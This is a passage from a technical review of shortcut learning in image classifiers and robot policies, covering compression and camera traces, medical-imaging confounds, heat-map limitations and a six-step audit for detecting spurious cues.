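In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) propose that encoders learn these traces because the traces help predict the label or caption in the training data. They measure this link with Cramér's V, which is 0 if two properties are unrelated and 1 if they correspond perfectly. Cramér's V between JPEG setting and class was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000. Networks trained on the larger version were also more sensitive to compression and camera type.

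That comparison is only suggestive. With so many classes, the uncorrected formula for Cramér's V gives roughly 0.03 and 0.04 by chance. Some difference remains after allowing for this, but the two collections also differ in size and content.

A controlled experiment provides much stronger evidence. The team defined 22 JPEG settings and randomly assigned one to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They recompressed every training picture, using its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise, and trained a ResNet50 at each of several values of $p$ from 0 to 100%. About 45 classes share each setting, so even at 100%, a rule based on the setting alone would be right only 2.2% of the time. The cue helps only when combined with other information in the picture.

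The team tested each network on the original test pictures and on copies recompressed the same way as its training pictures. As $p$ increased, accuracy rose on the recompressed copies and fell on the originals, though the fall was noticeable only when the link was strong. Both test sets show the same objects, so the networks trained with a strong link were using the compression as a cue. SNAP's results lack this kind of evidence.

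Encoding and distraction also increased with $p$, and not just for compression. The networks encoded more about resizing, camera maker and aperture, although the team had not linked these to the classes. The networks seem to have retained more fine pixel detail in general. The team found similar effects with two transformers, and when they linked resizing, rather than compression, to the class. A perfect link in some classes had a stronger effect than a partial link in all classes.

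In all these networks, the early layers contained clear information about compression. The deeper layers lost some of this information in a network trained on the original ImageNet, but it kept increasing in one trained with a strong link. Zhu and colleagues found a similar loss for lighting. In the last block of layers of their ordinary network, a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the lighting fell by nearly half. Networks thus tend to lose such information in their deeper layers unless it helps with the training task.

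Camera settings are harder to study in this way because nobody can change them after taking the photograph. Stojnić and colleagues instead selected pictures from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images. About 40 million of those images had camera metadata. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

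They then made three sets of 6.4 million pictures, which differed in how strongly the topic was associated with the combination of camera maker, aperture, exposure time and ISO. A random selection had a Cramér's V of 0.255. Keeping only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination raised it to 0.396, and balancing the topics within each combination lowered it to 0.166.

Camera type consistently affected networks trained on the set with the strongest link the most, and tended to affect those trained on the set with the weakest link the least. Object recognition was best with the weakest link and worst with the strongest. The results for encoding were less clear. This experiment is less well controlled than the compression experiment, because selecting pictures by topic also changes what they show.

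### Colour jitter, blur and adversarial removal

Stojnić and colleagues tested two remedies without adding any artificial link. The first randomly alters the training pictures. Blur alone reduced sensitivity to compression and resizing but had little effect on sensitivity to the camera. Combining blur with greyscale and colour jitter (random changes in colour and brightness) greatly reduced both sensitivities.

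The second remedy adds a linear layer to the output of a finished network. A classifier first learns to identify the JPEG setting from the layer's output. The layer then learns to make the classifier's predictions as uninformative as possible, while keeping its output close to the network's original output and pushing apart the outputs for pictures with the same setting. The two steps alternate. This is called adversarial training because the layer and the classifier are trained toward opposite objectives.

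The table shows the results for a ResNet50. Distraction is the difference, in percentage points, between the favourable and unfavourable arrangements.

| Remedy | JPEG setting identified | Camera maker identified | Distraction by JPEG | Distraction by camera type | Object recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 23.8% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Jitter, greyscale and blur | 30.7% | 21.4% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
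| Adversarial layer | 31.2% | 19.4% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

Even with both remedies, a linear classifier could identify the setting and the camera maker more often than by guessing (17% and 11%). But compression almost stopped distracting the network, so a network can keep a trace without relying on it much. The adversarial layer learned only from JPEG settings but also reduced sensitivity to the camera. Together, the two remedies lowered object recognition by 1.7 points in this network. In other pretrained networks, the added layer either left recognition unchanged or improved it slightly.

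Colour jitter, greyscale and blur also raised accuracy on artworks and other unusual renderings of ImageNet objects from 34.5% to 37.7%, and on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. These gains may not come from less reliance on recording traces, since training on greyscale pictures could itself help with black-and-white sketches. None of these changes imitates a lamp in a new position, and colour jitter can harm performance when colour is part of the intended pattern, as it is for many leaf diseases.

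### When the camera angle goes with the task

Like the lamp, camera angle can become a cue if it varies with the label. The clearest evidence comes from robot policies, programs that turn camera pictures, and often a written instruction, into movements. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million recorded robot episodes that developers use to train such policies. Its many smaller datasets were recorded independently, with different robots, backgrounds and camera positions. Of the 182,158 tasks in the pool, only 165 occur in more than one dataset.

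A picture can therefore reveal which dataset it resembles, which narrows down the task, so a policy can learn to act without using the instruction. In a simulated test, the researchers told three policies trained on the pooled datasets to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in a different dataset from the spoon task.

The same problem can arise within a single dataset. In one dataset, people moving around the laboratory changed the background when the task changed. In another, only the lighting changed, occasionally and independently of the task, and this did not create a shortcut.

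Xing and colleagues measure the link between the task $u$ and the recording conditions $v$ by their normalised mutual information,

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)},$$

where the entropy $H$ measures variety in bits. Suppose that two equally large datasets have no tasks or conditions in common, and that tasks and conditions are independent within each. The researchers show that $\bar I$ is then

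$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ is the sum of the entropies of the tasks and conditions within the two datasets. If each dataset has one task and one camera angle, $C=0$ and $\bar I=1$. With four equally common tasks and four equally common angles in each, $C=8$ and $\bar I$ falls to one third.

The cue is still present despite the lower value. The mutual information $I$ is one bit in both cases because the angle still reveals the dataset. But the angle no longer identifies a single task, so the policy must use the instruction or other parts of the picture to choose among four tasks.

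The researchers tested this with a simulated arm that had to fetch a bowl from different places. In training, they showed one set of places from one range of camera angles and a second set from another range. In the test, they swapped the ranges. Widening the ranges or bringing them closer together made all three policies rely less on the angle. But when the researchers increased the number of angles from two to ten by giving every task its own angle, one policy's success in the swapped test fell to zero.

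They also tested a real robot arm with two cameras. In training, each of two target objects was paired with only one camera. When the cameras were swapped, a pretrained policy called $\pi_0$ succeeded in 20% of trials. Human raters scored each video 1 if the robot clearly followed the camera angle instead of the instruction, 0.5 if this was unclear and 0 if it did not. The average score was 0.6.

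Adding demonstrations of a third object from both cameras raised success to 75% and lowered the shortcut score to 0. The first two objects were still paired with one camera each, so the angle could still serve as a cue, but the policy no longer appeared to use it. Adding computer-generated views from the opposite camera instead gave 55% success and a score of 0.15. Each condition had only about ten trials, but the differences are large.

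Xing and colleagues did not identify which cues the policies trained on the full pool use. In that pool, the camera angle, background and robot often change together. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a later paper on robot policies, notes that more data reduces the problem only if it adds the relevant variation.

### When the camera never moves

A constant camera angle can't predict the task, so it can't be a cue, but it can lead a policy to learn positions in the picture instead of positions in space. Suppose a camera looks straight down at a table, and each centimetre on the table corresponds to 5 pixels. A policy trained only with the camera in that position can learn to reach one centimetre further for every 5 pixels, which is correct until the camera moves. If someone then moves the camera 5 centimetres sideways, every object shifts by 25 pixels in the picture and the robot reaches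 5 centimetres off target.

A policy trained with many camera positions may still not learn the geometry between camera and robot. In *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained policies on pictures from many camera positions, using two versions of each of six simulated tasks. In one version, the robot, table and floor were always arranged the same way, so the table and floor showed where the camera was relative to the robot. In the other, the arrangement varied. A standard policy did worse on all six tasks when the arrangement varied, which suggests that it had been using the table and floor as landmarks.

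The second version may also be harder because the robot and table appear in more positions. But giving the policy the camera's position helped most in that version, which supports the landmark explanation. The researchers did this by adding six numbers to each pixel that describe its line of sight in space. This improved all three policies tested on all six tasks, by 0.4 to 34.8 percentage points. *Homeward* (2026) instead leaves the policy unchanged and reconstructs the original camera's view from the displaced camera's picture.

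Benchmarks that move the camera at test time can measure how much performance a policy loses. A lower success rate doesn't show the cause, but the robot's movements may. A policy that has linked the camera angle to the task will tend to go for the wrong object, while one that has learned positions in the image will tend to go for the right object and miss.

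## How can one find out which cue a model uses?

A robot's movements can suggest which cue it relies on, but a classifier outputs only a label, and a correct label doesn't show which cue the classifier used. Developers therefore need separate checks, which differ in what they can establish.

Training a new model on the suspected cue alone, as in Noyan's eight-pixel test, shows only whether the cue is available. To find out whether a finished model uses it, the developer has to remove, swap or insert the cue in test images and check whether the model's answers change. Testing availability first makes sense because those tests take little work and show which cues are worth removing or inserting.

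### An audit of knee X-rays

*Deep Learning for Schatzker Classification on Anteroposterior Radiographs* (Na and Ahn, 2026) audited a network on a public collection of 421 front-view knee X-rays from 186 patients at one hospital. The Schatzker classification sorts fractures of the top of the shinbone into six types, which surgeons use to choose a treatment. Of the patients, 128 had such a fracture, and nearly all of the other 58 had some other fracture of the upper shinbone. The collection also includes an expert's mask of the shinbone for almost every image.

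The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on images cropped around the shinbone and kept each patient's images on one side of the split. They repeated everything with five random seeds, redrawing the split for each seed. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy for each class so that a large class cannot dominate.

On the first task, telling the 128 patients from the other 58, the network scored 0.833, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A logistic regression that received no pixels scored 0.814. Its inputs included the patient's age, the injured side, the size of the images, and whether the collection also contained a CT scan of the knee. Doctors order a CT scan when they suspect this kind of fracture, so 126 of the 128 fracture patients had one, compared with 24 of the other 58. The rule "no CT scan, no fracture" alone scores

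$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{126}{128}+\frac{34}{58}\right)\approx 0.785.$$

The label is therefore closely tied to the route a patient took through the hospital. This doesn't show that the network used that route, because it never received the CT variable and two models can reach similar scores from different information. Na and Ahn rejected the task as a measure of how well a network reads X-rays. A more direct check would score the network only on the 150 patients who had a CT scan, although just 24 of them lacked the fracture.

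The second task was to identify the type of fracture in the 128 patients who had one. Nearly all of them had a CT scan, so whether a patient had been scanned no longer helped, and the performance of the model without pixels fell almost to chance. The researchers then trained new models on different parts of the images.

| Input | Balanced accuracy, six types |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.167 |
| Metadata, no pixels | 0.177 |
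| Mask alone, 48 × 48 grid | 0.159 |
| Mask alone, 16 × 16 grid | 0.213 |
| Whole image, shinbone erased | 0.257 |
| Whole image | 0.297 |
| Crop around the shinbone | 0.345 |
| Shinbone alone | 0.367 |

### Why one erasure can mislead

With the shinbone blacked out, the network kept about half of the cropped network's advantage over guessing:

$$\frac{0.257-0.167}{0.345-0.167}\approx 0.51.$$

When Na and Ahn blacked out everything except the shinbone, instead of the shinbone itself, the score rose to 0.367. The bone therefore contains more usable information than everything around it, although the first test alone suggests that a network barely needs the bone it is supposed to classify.

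The second erasure is necessary because different parts of an image can contain the same information. Suppose that in the veneer photographs the wood and the table each fully identify the label. Erasing the wood leaves the score at 100%, which makes the wood look irrelevant. Erasing the table also leaves the score at 100%, which shows that the wood is sufficient. If the wood contained no information, the second score would be 50%, but the first would still be 100%, because it measures only what a model can do without the wood.

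Both erasures test which cues are available in the images. Na and Ahn trained a new network for each version of the images, so the 0.257 shows that a network can learn something about the fracture type without the bone's pixels. It doesn't show that the network trained on the crops relied on anything outside the bone. Testing that would have required giving that network the erased images without retraining it, and a low score might have been due to missingness bias.

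The network scored lower with the whole image than with the shinbone alone, even though the whole image contains the shinbone. Na and Ahn take this as further evidence that the useful information is concentrated in the bone. But with so few patients, the network may have had trouble finding the relevant part of a large image. The shinbone image also includes the edge of the expert's mask, which the whole image does not.

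The annotator knew the diagnosis, so this edge could leak the label in both erasures. To estimate the leak, the researchers reduced each mask to a 16 × 16 grid and trained a logistic regression on the grid alone. The regression scored 0.213, about half of the erased network's advantage over guessing. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant (p = 0.065), but that is weak evidence that they perform equally well.

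The estimate also depends on the grid. With 48 × 48 cells, the score fell to chance, which Na and Ahn attribute to training a model with 2,304 inputs on about 220 images. That is plausible, but even the coarse grid has 256 inputs, more than the number of training images, and they chose neither size in advance. Such a test can therefore fail because the model was poorly chosen, even when the cue is present.

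The mask explains even less when the task is to separate type VI, which the network recognised best, from the other five types. On this task the mask scored 0.545 and the erased image 0.685, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Damage to the neighbouring bones and soft tissue may account for the difference, in which case a network could be using real signs of injury outside the target bone.

### An explanation that failed its test

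The network recognised type IV fractures in only 2 of 50 attempts (ten patients with five seeds each). It classified 54% of the attempts as types I to III, although those types affect the outer side of the knee and type IV affects the inner side. Na and Ahn had randomly flipped the training images from left to right. They suspected that this made the network confuse the two sides, because flipping teaches a network to treat mirror images alike.

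The researchers tested the idea by training without flips. The network recognised type IV in 5 of 50 attempts, compared with 3 of 50 in a matching run with flips, and it still classified 56% as types I to III. They withdrew the explanation, even though it had fitted the pattern of errors well. A single front view may not show the difference clearly, or ten patients may be too few to learn from.

With only five seeds, the statistical tests could also easily miss a moderate difference. The large differences, such as the 0.111 between the two erasures, are much less likely to be due to chance. But all the patients came from one hospital, so the scores don't measure how well the network would do at other hospitals.

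### Naming the source of an image

A developer can run these checks only on cues that someone has thought of. For a more open-ended check, a developer can train a classifier to name the source of each image, as Torralba and Efros did with twelve datasets. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated this with three large web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp, using a million training images from each. Their network correctly named the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

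Liu and He also split one collection at random into three invented sources. A network could memorise which training image belonged to which source if there were few enough images, but its accuracy on new images stayed at about 33%, the level of chance. A network can identify the source of new images only if the sources differ in ways that recur throughout each one.

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) looked for these differences by reducing the images from the same three collections to one kind of information at a time and training a new classifier on what remained. They trained for less time than Liu and He, so their accuracy on unchanged images was slightly lower.

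| What remained of each image | Accuracy in naming the source |
|---|---|
| Everything | 82.0% |
| Patches of 16 × 16 pixels in random order | 80.1% |
| Fine detail only, in grey | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel | 73.1% |
| Coarse structure only, in grey | 70.4% |
| A one-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Single pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

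Average colour helped mainly because YFCC's pictures are darker. The captions, which a vision-language model wrote, contain no pixels, so the collections must also differ in what they show. For example, YFCC has many outdoor scenes with people, while DataComp has many products on plain backgrounds. As with the two erasures of the knee images, the percentages overlap, so they cannot be added or subtracted.

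Each row of the table also shows only that some information is available, not that the original classifiers use it, and what they use is disputed. Liu and He's classifiers still reached 75 to 81% accuracy after noise, blur or colour changes were added to the images, so they inferred that technical traces such as compression were not the main factor. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, attributing the accuracy in its own experiments to differences in image resolution rather than content.

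That paper's classifiers were trained on only 10,000 images per source. If Marty and colleagues are right that small datasets favour simple rules, this could have made the classifiers more likely to rely on resolution. But the captions show only that content is available as a cue, so even a network trained on a million full images might rely mostly on resolution.

Networks can tell medical collections apart even more easily. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) gave chest X-rays from four collections the same size, file format and compression, then cropped them to the lungs and covered the top corners, where markings often appear. A ResNet50 still identified the source collection with an average F1 score of 0.993. It reached 0.886 with only thin outlines of the organs and bones. A segmentation network drew these outlines, so its errors may have helped reveal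 the source, as may differences between the patients.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports that models can identify which of these four collections an image came from with near-perfect accuracy, and links this to the drop in accuracy when diagnostic networks trained on one collection are tested on another.

### Applying the test to a laboratory's own sessions

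A laboratory can treat each session as a source and train a classifier to predict which session a picture came from. The simplest version uses pictures of one class only, because otherwise the classifier could infer the session from the object. For example, if the laboratory photographed oak in four sessions, the classifier would predict the session of each oak picture, and guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The test pictures must show pieces of oak that do not appear in the training pictures, or the classifier could succeed by recognising individual pieces.

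Even then, the oak in one session might have come from a different tree. To rule this out, the laboratory could photograph the same 20 pieces in every session, then train on 15 of them and test on the other five. As a control, it could assign the pictures to four invented sessions at random, as Liu and He did with their collections. If the score on new pieces is clearly above 25%, something is wrong with the procedure.

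If the classifier can identify the real sessions, the laboratory can reduce the pictures to one kind of information at a time, as Zeng and colleagues did. Success with average colour alone would point to the lamp or the camera's colour settings. Success with fine detail would suggest focus, noise, sharpening or compression, and success with outlines would suggest the camera's position. A high score on pictures of the wood without its background would show that the trace is on the object itself.

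Recording sessions can differ even when their settings are identical. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) describes brain scans that one site recorded in three batches with the same scanners and settings. The third batch still formed the most distinct cluster in a pretrained network's output, though differences between the people scanned could have contributed.

A session's trace is harmful only if the session also predicts the label. One can measure how well it does so by treating the session as the cue in the first section's formula for the best cue-based rule. If eight of ten equally large sessions each contain only one kind of wood and the other two contain equal amounts of both, the best rule is right $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 90\%$ of the time.

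### Removing and inserting a cue

A laboratory that knows a cue is available can test whether its trained model uses that cue. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) did this for skin cancer in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*. In their collection, 46% of the images of benign lesions and none of the images of malignant ones contained an oval coloured patch for calibrating colours. They trained a standard network on these images and then changed only the test images.

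The researchers first removed the patches from benign images by having software paint skin over them. The share of these images that the network correctly classified as benign fell from 99.9% to 78.8%. They then pasted patches into 361 malignant images, leaving out any in which the patch overlapped the lesion. The share correctly classified as malignant fell from 88.6% to 19.1%.

The two tests give very different impressions of how much the network relied on the patch. When a patch is removed, the network can still recognise a benign lesion by its other features, and the lesions photographed with patches seem to have been easy ones. Even with the patches painted over, the network did better on these images than on benign images that never had a patch, of which it got only 53.7% right. But an inserted patch conflicts with the lesion's real features, so the network's answer shows whether the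 patch or those features have more influence.

An edit can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to the cue, so both tests need controls. When Nauta and colleagues painted skin over the area where they would have inserted a patch, the predictions changed little. The large drop therefore came from the patch, not from what it covered.

The result is harder to interpret because inserting patches also impaired a second network, which the team had trained on images with the patches painted out. This network could not have learned that patches mean benign, yet its share of correct answers on malignant images fell from 83.9% to 51.2%. The researchers suggest that it made more errors because it had never seen a patch.

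Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) report a similar effect with the dark corners that a skin microscope's round lens can leave in an image. Their results suggest that a network trained on images without dark corners tends to treat them as a sign of melanoma, and that adding artificial ones to the training images reduces this tendency.

Some of the original network's 69.5-point drop may therefore not come from a learned shortcut. Subtracting the second network's 32.7-point drop leaves about 37 points as a rough estimate of the shortcut's effect. This estimate is probably low, because the original network had seen thousands of patches, so they were less likely to disrupt its predictions.

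A change of lamp or camera is harder to imitate by editing, since a simple colour change cannot move a highlight or a shadow. The laboratory can instead photograph the same pieces again under the other lamp. If the classifier changes its answer for most of them, it uses the lighting as a cue. As a control, the laboratory can also rephotograph the pieces under the original lamp to measure how often the answer changes just from handling them again.

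### What a heat map adds

Heat maps seem to be a quicker way to find out what a model uses. *Grad-CAM*, one of the most popular methods, takes the grids of numbers that a late layer of the network computes from an image. It weights each grid by how strongly that grid raises the score for the chosen class, then adds the weighted grids into a coarse map of the influential regions. *SHAP* methods compare the model's output for the image with its output for a baseline image, and divide the difference among the pixels.

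Such a map can reveal a cue that sits in its own part of the image, such as the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs. But it doesn't show which property of the highlighted area the classifier uses. If the map highlights the wood in a veneer photograph, the classifier may be using the grain, the tint of the lamp or the sharpness of the lens, since all three affect the same pixels.

The dispute over web images has the same difficulty. Zeng and colleagues suggest that their source classifier might use objects to identify an image's source, because the bright regions in its Grad-CAM maps included a herd of elephants and a pen. But a classifier that relied on resolution might also produce bright regions along the elephants' edges.

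In the knee study's heat maps, only 16% of the heat fell in the outer margin of the crop, although the margin covers 51% of the crop. The shinbone is in the middle of the crop by design, so this rules out little more than a cue at the border. Na and Ahn had maps for just 24 patients and based no conclusions on them.

A bright region may not even mean that the model learned to rely on what is there. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with a faint watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. The networks trained with the 80/20 split clearly used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it became equally common in both classes. Networks trained with the watermark on half of each class stayed at 0.89 on both kinds of test images.

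The team then made heat maps with five methods, including Gradient SHAP but not Grad-CAM. The watermarked area received about twice the average importance under all three conditions. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained 45 to 67% of the variation in the area's importance. Whether the training watermarks had been informative or equally common in both classes explained only 2 to 3%.

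In many cases the maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which does not use the network at all. Storing the same pictures with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones reversed the effect for some methods, which then gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it.

In a second experiment, closer to a change in lighting, the team trained networks to tell animals from vehicles, with half of the animal pictures darkened and half of the vehicle pictures brightened. The AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer depended on the class, so the networks had relied heavily on brightness. Yet the maps gave the brightness channel about the same importance as for networks trained without a link between brightness and class.

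These results come from one common type of network with the methods' default settings, and other combinations may do better. A map that gives some importance to an uninformative watermark may also be correct, because the network might need to detect the watermark to cancel its effect on the animal underneath. But a developer who saw such a map would probably conclude that the network was using the watermark as a shortcut.

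Heat maps can also miss a cue that the model uses. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch in the training images and then misclassified sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM could not explain this mistake, because the patch was not in the test image. Identifying the training images that most influenced the answer, and the most influential pixels in them, revealed the patch. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) tested heat-map methods on artificial logic problems whose necessary inputs were known exactly. None of the methods found all the necessary inputs in every case.

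Saliency maps are more useful when combined across many images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up the saliency in each named region across a set of images. This revealed artificial shortcuts that occurred in only a small fraction of images, including some that affected accuracy too little to show up in an ordinary test.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides the images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance for each of three models, and tests whether the rankings differ. Because the models receive the same images, a striking object should raise the rank of its block in all three, so it should affect the comparison less. The remaining differences may be small, as in Clark and colleagues' experiment, but a test can still detect them with enough images.

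### Searching a model's internal representations

Some recent tools search for cues in an *embedding*, the list of numbers into which a network converts an image before giving an answer. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, combine 20 detection methods in one program. If $E$ is the embedding, $Y$ the label and $A$ a possible cue, the program looks for evidence that

$$I(E;A\mid Y)>0,$$

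meaning that the embedding contains information about the cue beyond what the label already gives away. With the session as $A$, this is the same idea as naming the session from pictures of a single class.

The team tested 12 of the methods on artificial embeddings. Three reported a cue every time, even when there was none. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to report a cue eliminated false alarms, and eight did so when the cue was moderate or strong. Only five reported a weak cue, including the three that always did, so the rule would have missed it. On real chest X-rays, the team looked for traces of the patient's sex, age and race, so it is still unclear how well the program detects recording cues.

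As with compression in Stojnić and colleagues' experiments, a cue can remain in an embedding and hardly affect the final answer.

Two other tools aim to show more directly what the model uses. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups maps of where a cue contributes to the model's answers, so it can find several shortcuts in one model. *Hide and Seek* (2026) hides concepts in the image and measures how much each matters to the answer. In a test at eleven levels of an artificial shortcut, the importance of the real concepts fell as the network came to depend on the shortcut. This importance had a correlation with accuracy on images without the shortcut of 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on another. For a rival method, the correlation on the first dataset was −0.84, which means its importance scores tended to move in the wrong direction, rising as accuracy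 fell.

### An audit in six steps

A laboratory with a trained classifier could run the checks in this order:

1. **Compare the records with the labels.** For each recorded condition, such as session, lamp, camera and operator, calculate how often the best rule based on it would be right. A result well above the share of the largest class means that the condition could support a shortcut if it leaves a trace in the images. A low result clears that condition on its own, but not combinations of conditions or anything that nobody recorded.

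2. **Train small models on the metadata, the background and the mask.** Keep images of the same object together, and add a run with shuffled labels. A high score shows that the cue is available. A low one is weaker evidence, because another model might succeed. If the run with shuffled labels beats guessing, the procedure itself is faulty.

3. **Train a classifier to name the session within one class.** Success means that sessions leave a trace in the pictures, and repeating the test on cut-out objects shows whether masking would remove it. The trace can support a shortcut only if the first step found a link between session and label.

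4. **Train on the object alone and on everything except the object.** If both versions score well, the label is available from either part. If only the surroundings do, the images may not show the intended pattern clearly enough to learn. If only the object does, the background is probably not the problem, but the lamp, the camera or the mask's outline still could be.

5. **Change each available cue in front of the finished model.** Include a control edit or a repeated photograph. If the answers change much more often than in the control, the model uses the cue. If they do not change after a removal, insert the cue into the opposite class before clearing it, since the model may have fallen back on other features.

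6. **Look for cues that nobody suspected.** Use heat maps and searches of the embedding to suggest candidates, then test each one as in the fifth step. If these tools find nothing, an undetected cue is still possible, especially one that affects the whole image.

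## What can a test on shifted data show?

An audit can check only the cues that someone suspects or a search tool finds. A test on shifted data doesn't require anyone to identify the cues first, because a new lamp, camera or site alters every cue that depends on it, including those nobody has noticed. The meaning of the score depends on what changed and what stayed the same.

### A ladder of tests

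The table lists six tests, from the one that changes least about the images to the one that changes most.

| Test | What is new in the test images | Cues it can expose | Cues it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | the individual images | accidents of single images | any cue that recurs in the collection |
| Split by subject | the patients or objects | features of one patient or object | lamp, camera, site |
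| Split by session | the sessions | traces of a single session | conditions that follow the label in every session |
| New camera or lamp | one chosen condition | traces of that condition | everything that stayed the same |
| New site | many conditions at once | any cue that differs at the new site | cues that both sites share |
| Real use | potentially everything, including the mix of cases | any cue that fails in practice | cues that happen to keep working |

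The order is only a rough guide to how strict a test is. If the staff at a new site also photograph oak under a yellowish lamp, the tint rule will work there, but swapping the two lamps in the original laboratory would break it. Newer data may also fail to break a shortcut. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a collection of news articles, testing on later articles lowered average precision (a score from 0 to 1) only from 0.9995 to 0.9964, because the cue was the publishers' house style, which had not changed.

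### How random splits inflate accuracy

Random splits are most misleading when a collection contains many near-identical images. In *More slices, less truth*, Glavaški and Velicki (2022) measured this effect using heart MRI scans from 45 people, who were either healthy or had one of three heart conditions. Each scan consists of many slices, and neighbouring slices look almost the same.

A ResNet-50 trained to name the group was wrong 2.1% of the time on a random 10% of the images. When all the images of one person from each group were held back instead, it was wrong 46.8% of the time. For a network trained to tell men from women, the error rose from 1.0% to 16.0%.

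Another network, trained to name the person in each image, was wrong on only 1.5% of randomly chosen test images. Naming one of 45 people was therefore no harder than naming one of four groups, so a network could find the group by recognising the person. Either anatomy or traces of the scanning session could identify a person, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

The 46.8% error is a rough estimate because it comes from only four people. If their scans contain similar numbers of images, misclassifying every image from one person adds 25 percentage points to the error. In a simpler task with two people in the test set, nine networks had errors between 30% and 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the error was much higher on new people in all four of the study's direct comparisons, so there is little doubt that testing on new people raises it.

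*Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022) reports the same problem in optical coherence tomography, which uses light to scan tissue in layers. It also cites earlier work in which such splits raised accuracy by more than 29% for magnetic resonance images and by up to 41% for microscope images of tissue.

Large collections also have this problem. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines a popular set of brain tumour scans with 3,064 slices from 233 patients, or about 13 each. A random split almost always puts slices from the same patient in both the training and test sets, as with the repeated leaf pictures in PlantVillage. One later collection includes some of these scans. In its official test set, 201 images could be traced to a patient, and 95.5% of those had another slice from the same patient in the training set.

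Splitting by patient removes this overlap but not every cue. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) notes that almost all the tumour-free images in its collection come from one source. A network that recognises the source would still do well on new patients. Patient and session groups can also overlap. If one session includes several patients and some return for another, all the images linked in this way belong on the same side of the split.

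### Why a fall in accuracy does not prove a shortcut

Suppose the veneer classifier scores 95% in the laboratory and 75% at a sawmill. The sawmill's lighting may have broken a shortcut, but the images may also be harder to classify, since dusty or worn boards would be harder for an expert too. Even a careful attempt to keep the difficulty the same can fail. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built a new test set to resemble the original as closely as possible, and accuracy still dropped considerably. Accuracy on new pictures from the original setup is therefore a better baseline for a shifted test than the old test score.

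The mix of classes may also differ. If the classifier is right on 99% of oak and 91% of beech, it scores 95% on equal numbers of each. If only a tenth of the sawmill's boards are oak, the expected score is

$$0.1 \times 99 + 0.9 \times 91 = 91.8\%.$$

Balanced accuracy would stay at 95%, so reporting it removes this effect. It does not correct for a changed mix within a class, such as more worn boards among the beech. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) uses a model with two subgroups in new proportions to illustrate how scores can shift between similar test sets.

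Finally, the pattern the model was meant to learn may look different in the new data. The sawmill's oak may have a wider grain than the laboratory's, and a leaf disease looks different at an early stage. All these causes could contribute to the drop in performance from laboratory leaves to field leaves.

Statistical tools can narrow down the causes of a fall in performance. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides the fall into three parts: more of the hard examples that were already common in training, a changed relation between features and label, and examples that were rare or absent in training. Beech under the yellowish lamp never occurred in the veneer training set, so the fall after a lamp swap would mostly be counted in the third part, along with any fall due to blurry pictures or unusual wood.

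*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes software that detects whether the class mix or the imaging has changed. With 500 test images, the software correctly identified a changed class mix 85% of the time and changed imaging 89% of the time. Identifying a change doesn't show that it caused a model's errors.

### Changing one condition at a time

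Testing a model on the same objects under both the original and the shifted conditions rules out most other explanations for a drop in score. *Augment like there's no tomorrow* (2022) explains that if two test sets differ only by a known edit to the images, any difference in score must come from that edit. Testing on images from another hospital can reveal a failure but not its cause, because nobody can list everything that differs.

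The veneer laboratory can do this by rephotographing the same pieces, as in the audit, first with only the lamp changed and then with only the camera changed. The wood and the class mix stay the same, so neither can explain a drop in performance.

The laboratory should compare the answers piece by piece. Suppose that under the new lamp, the answers for 12 pieces change from right to wrong and those for 2 change from wrong to right. If the lamp had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this lopsided would occur about 1.3% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. *Homeward* uses it to compare robot policies on identical episodes.

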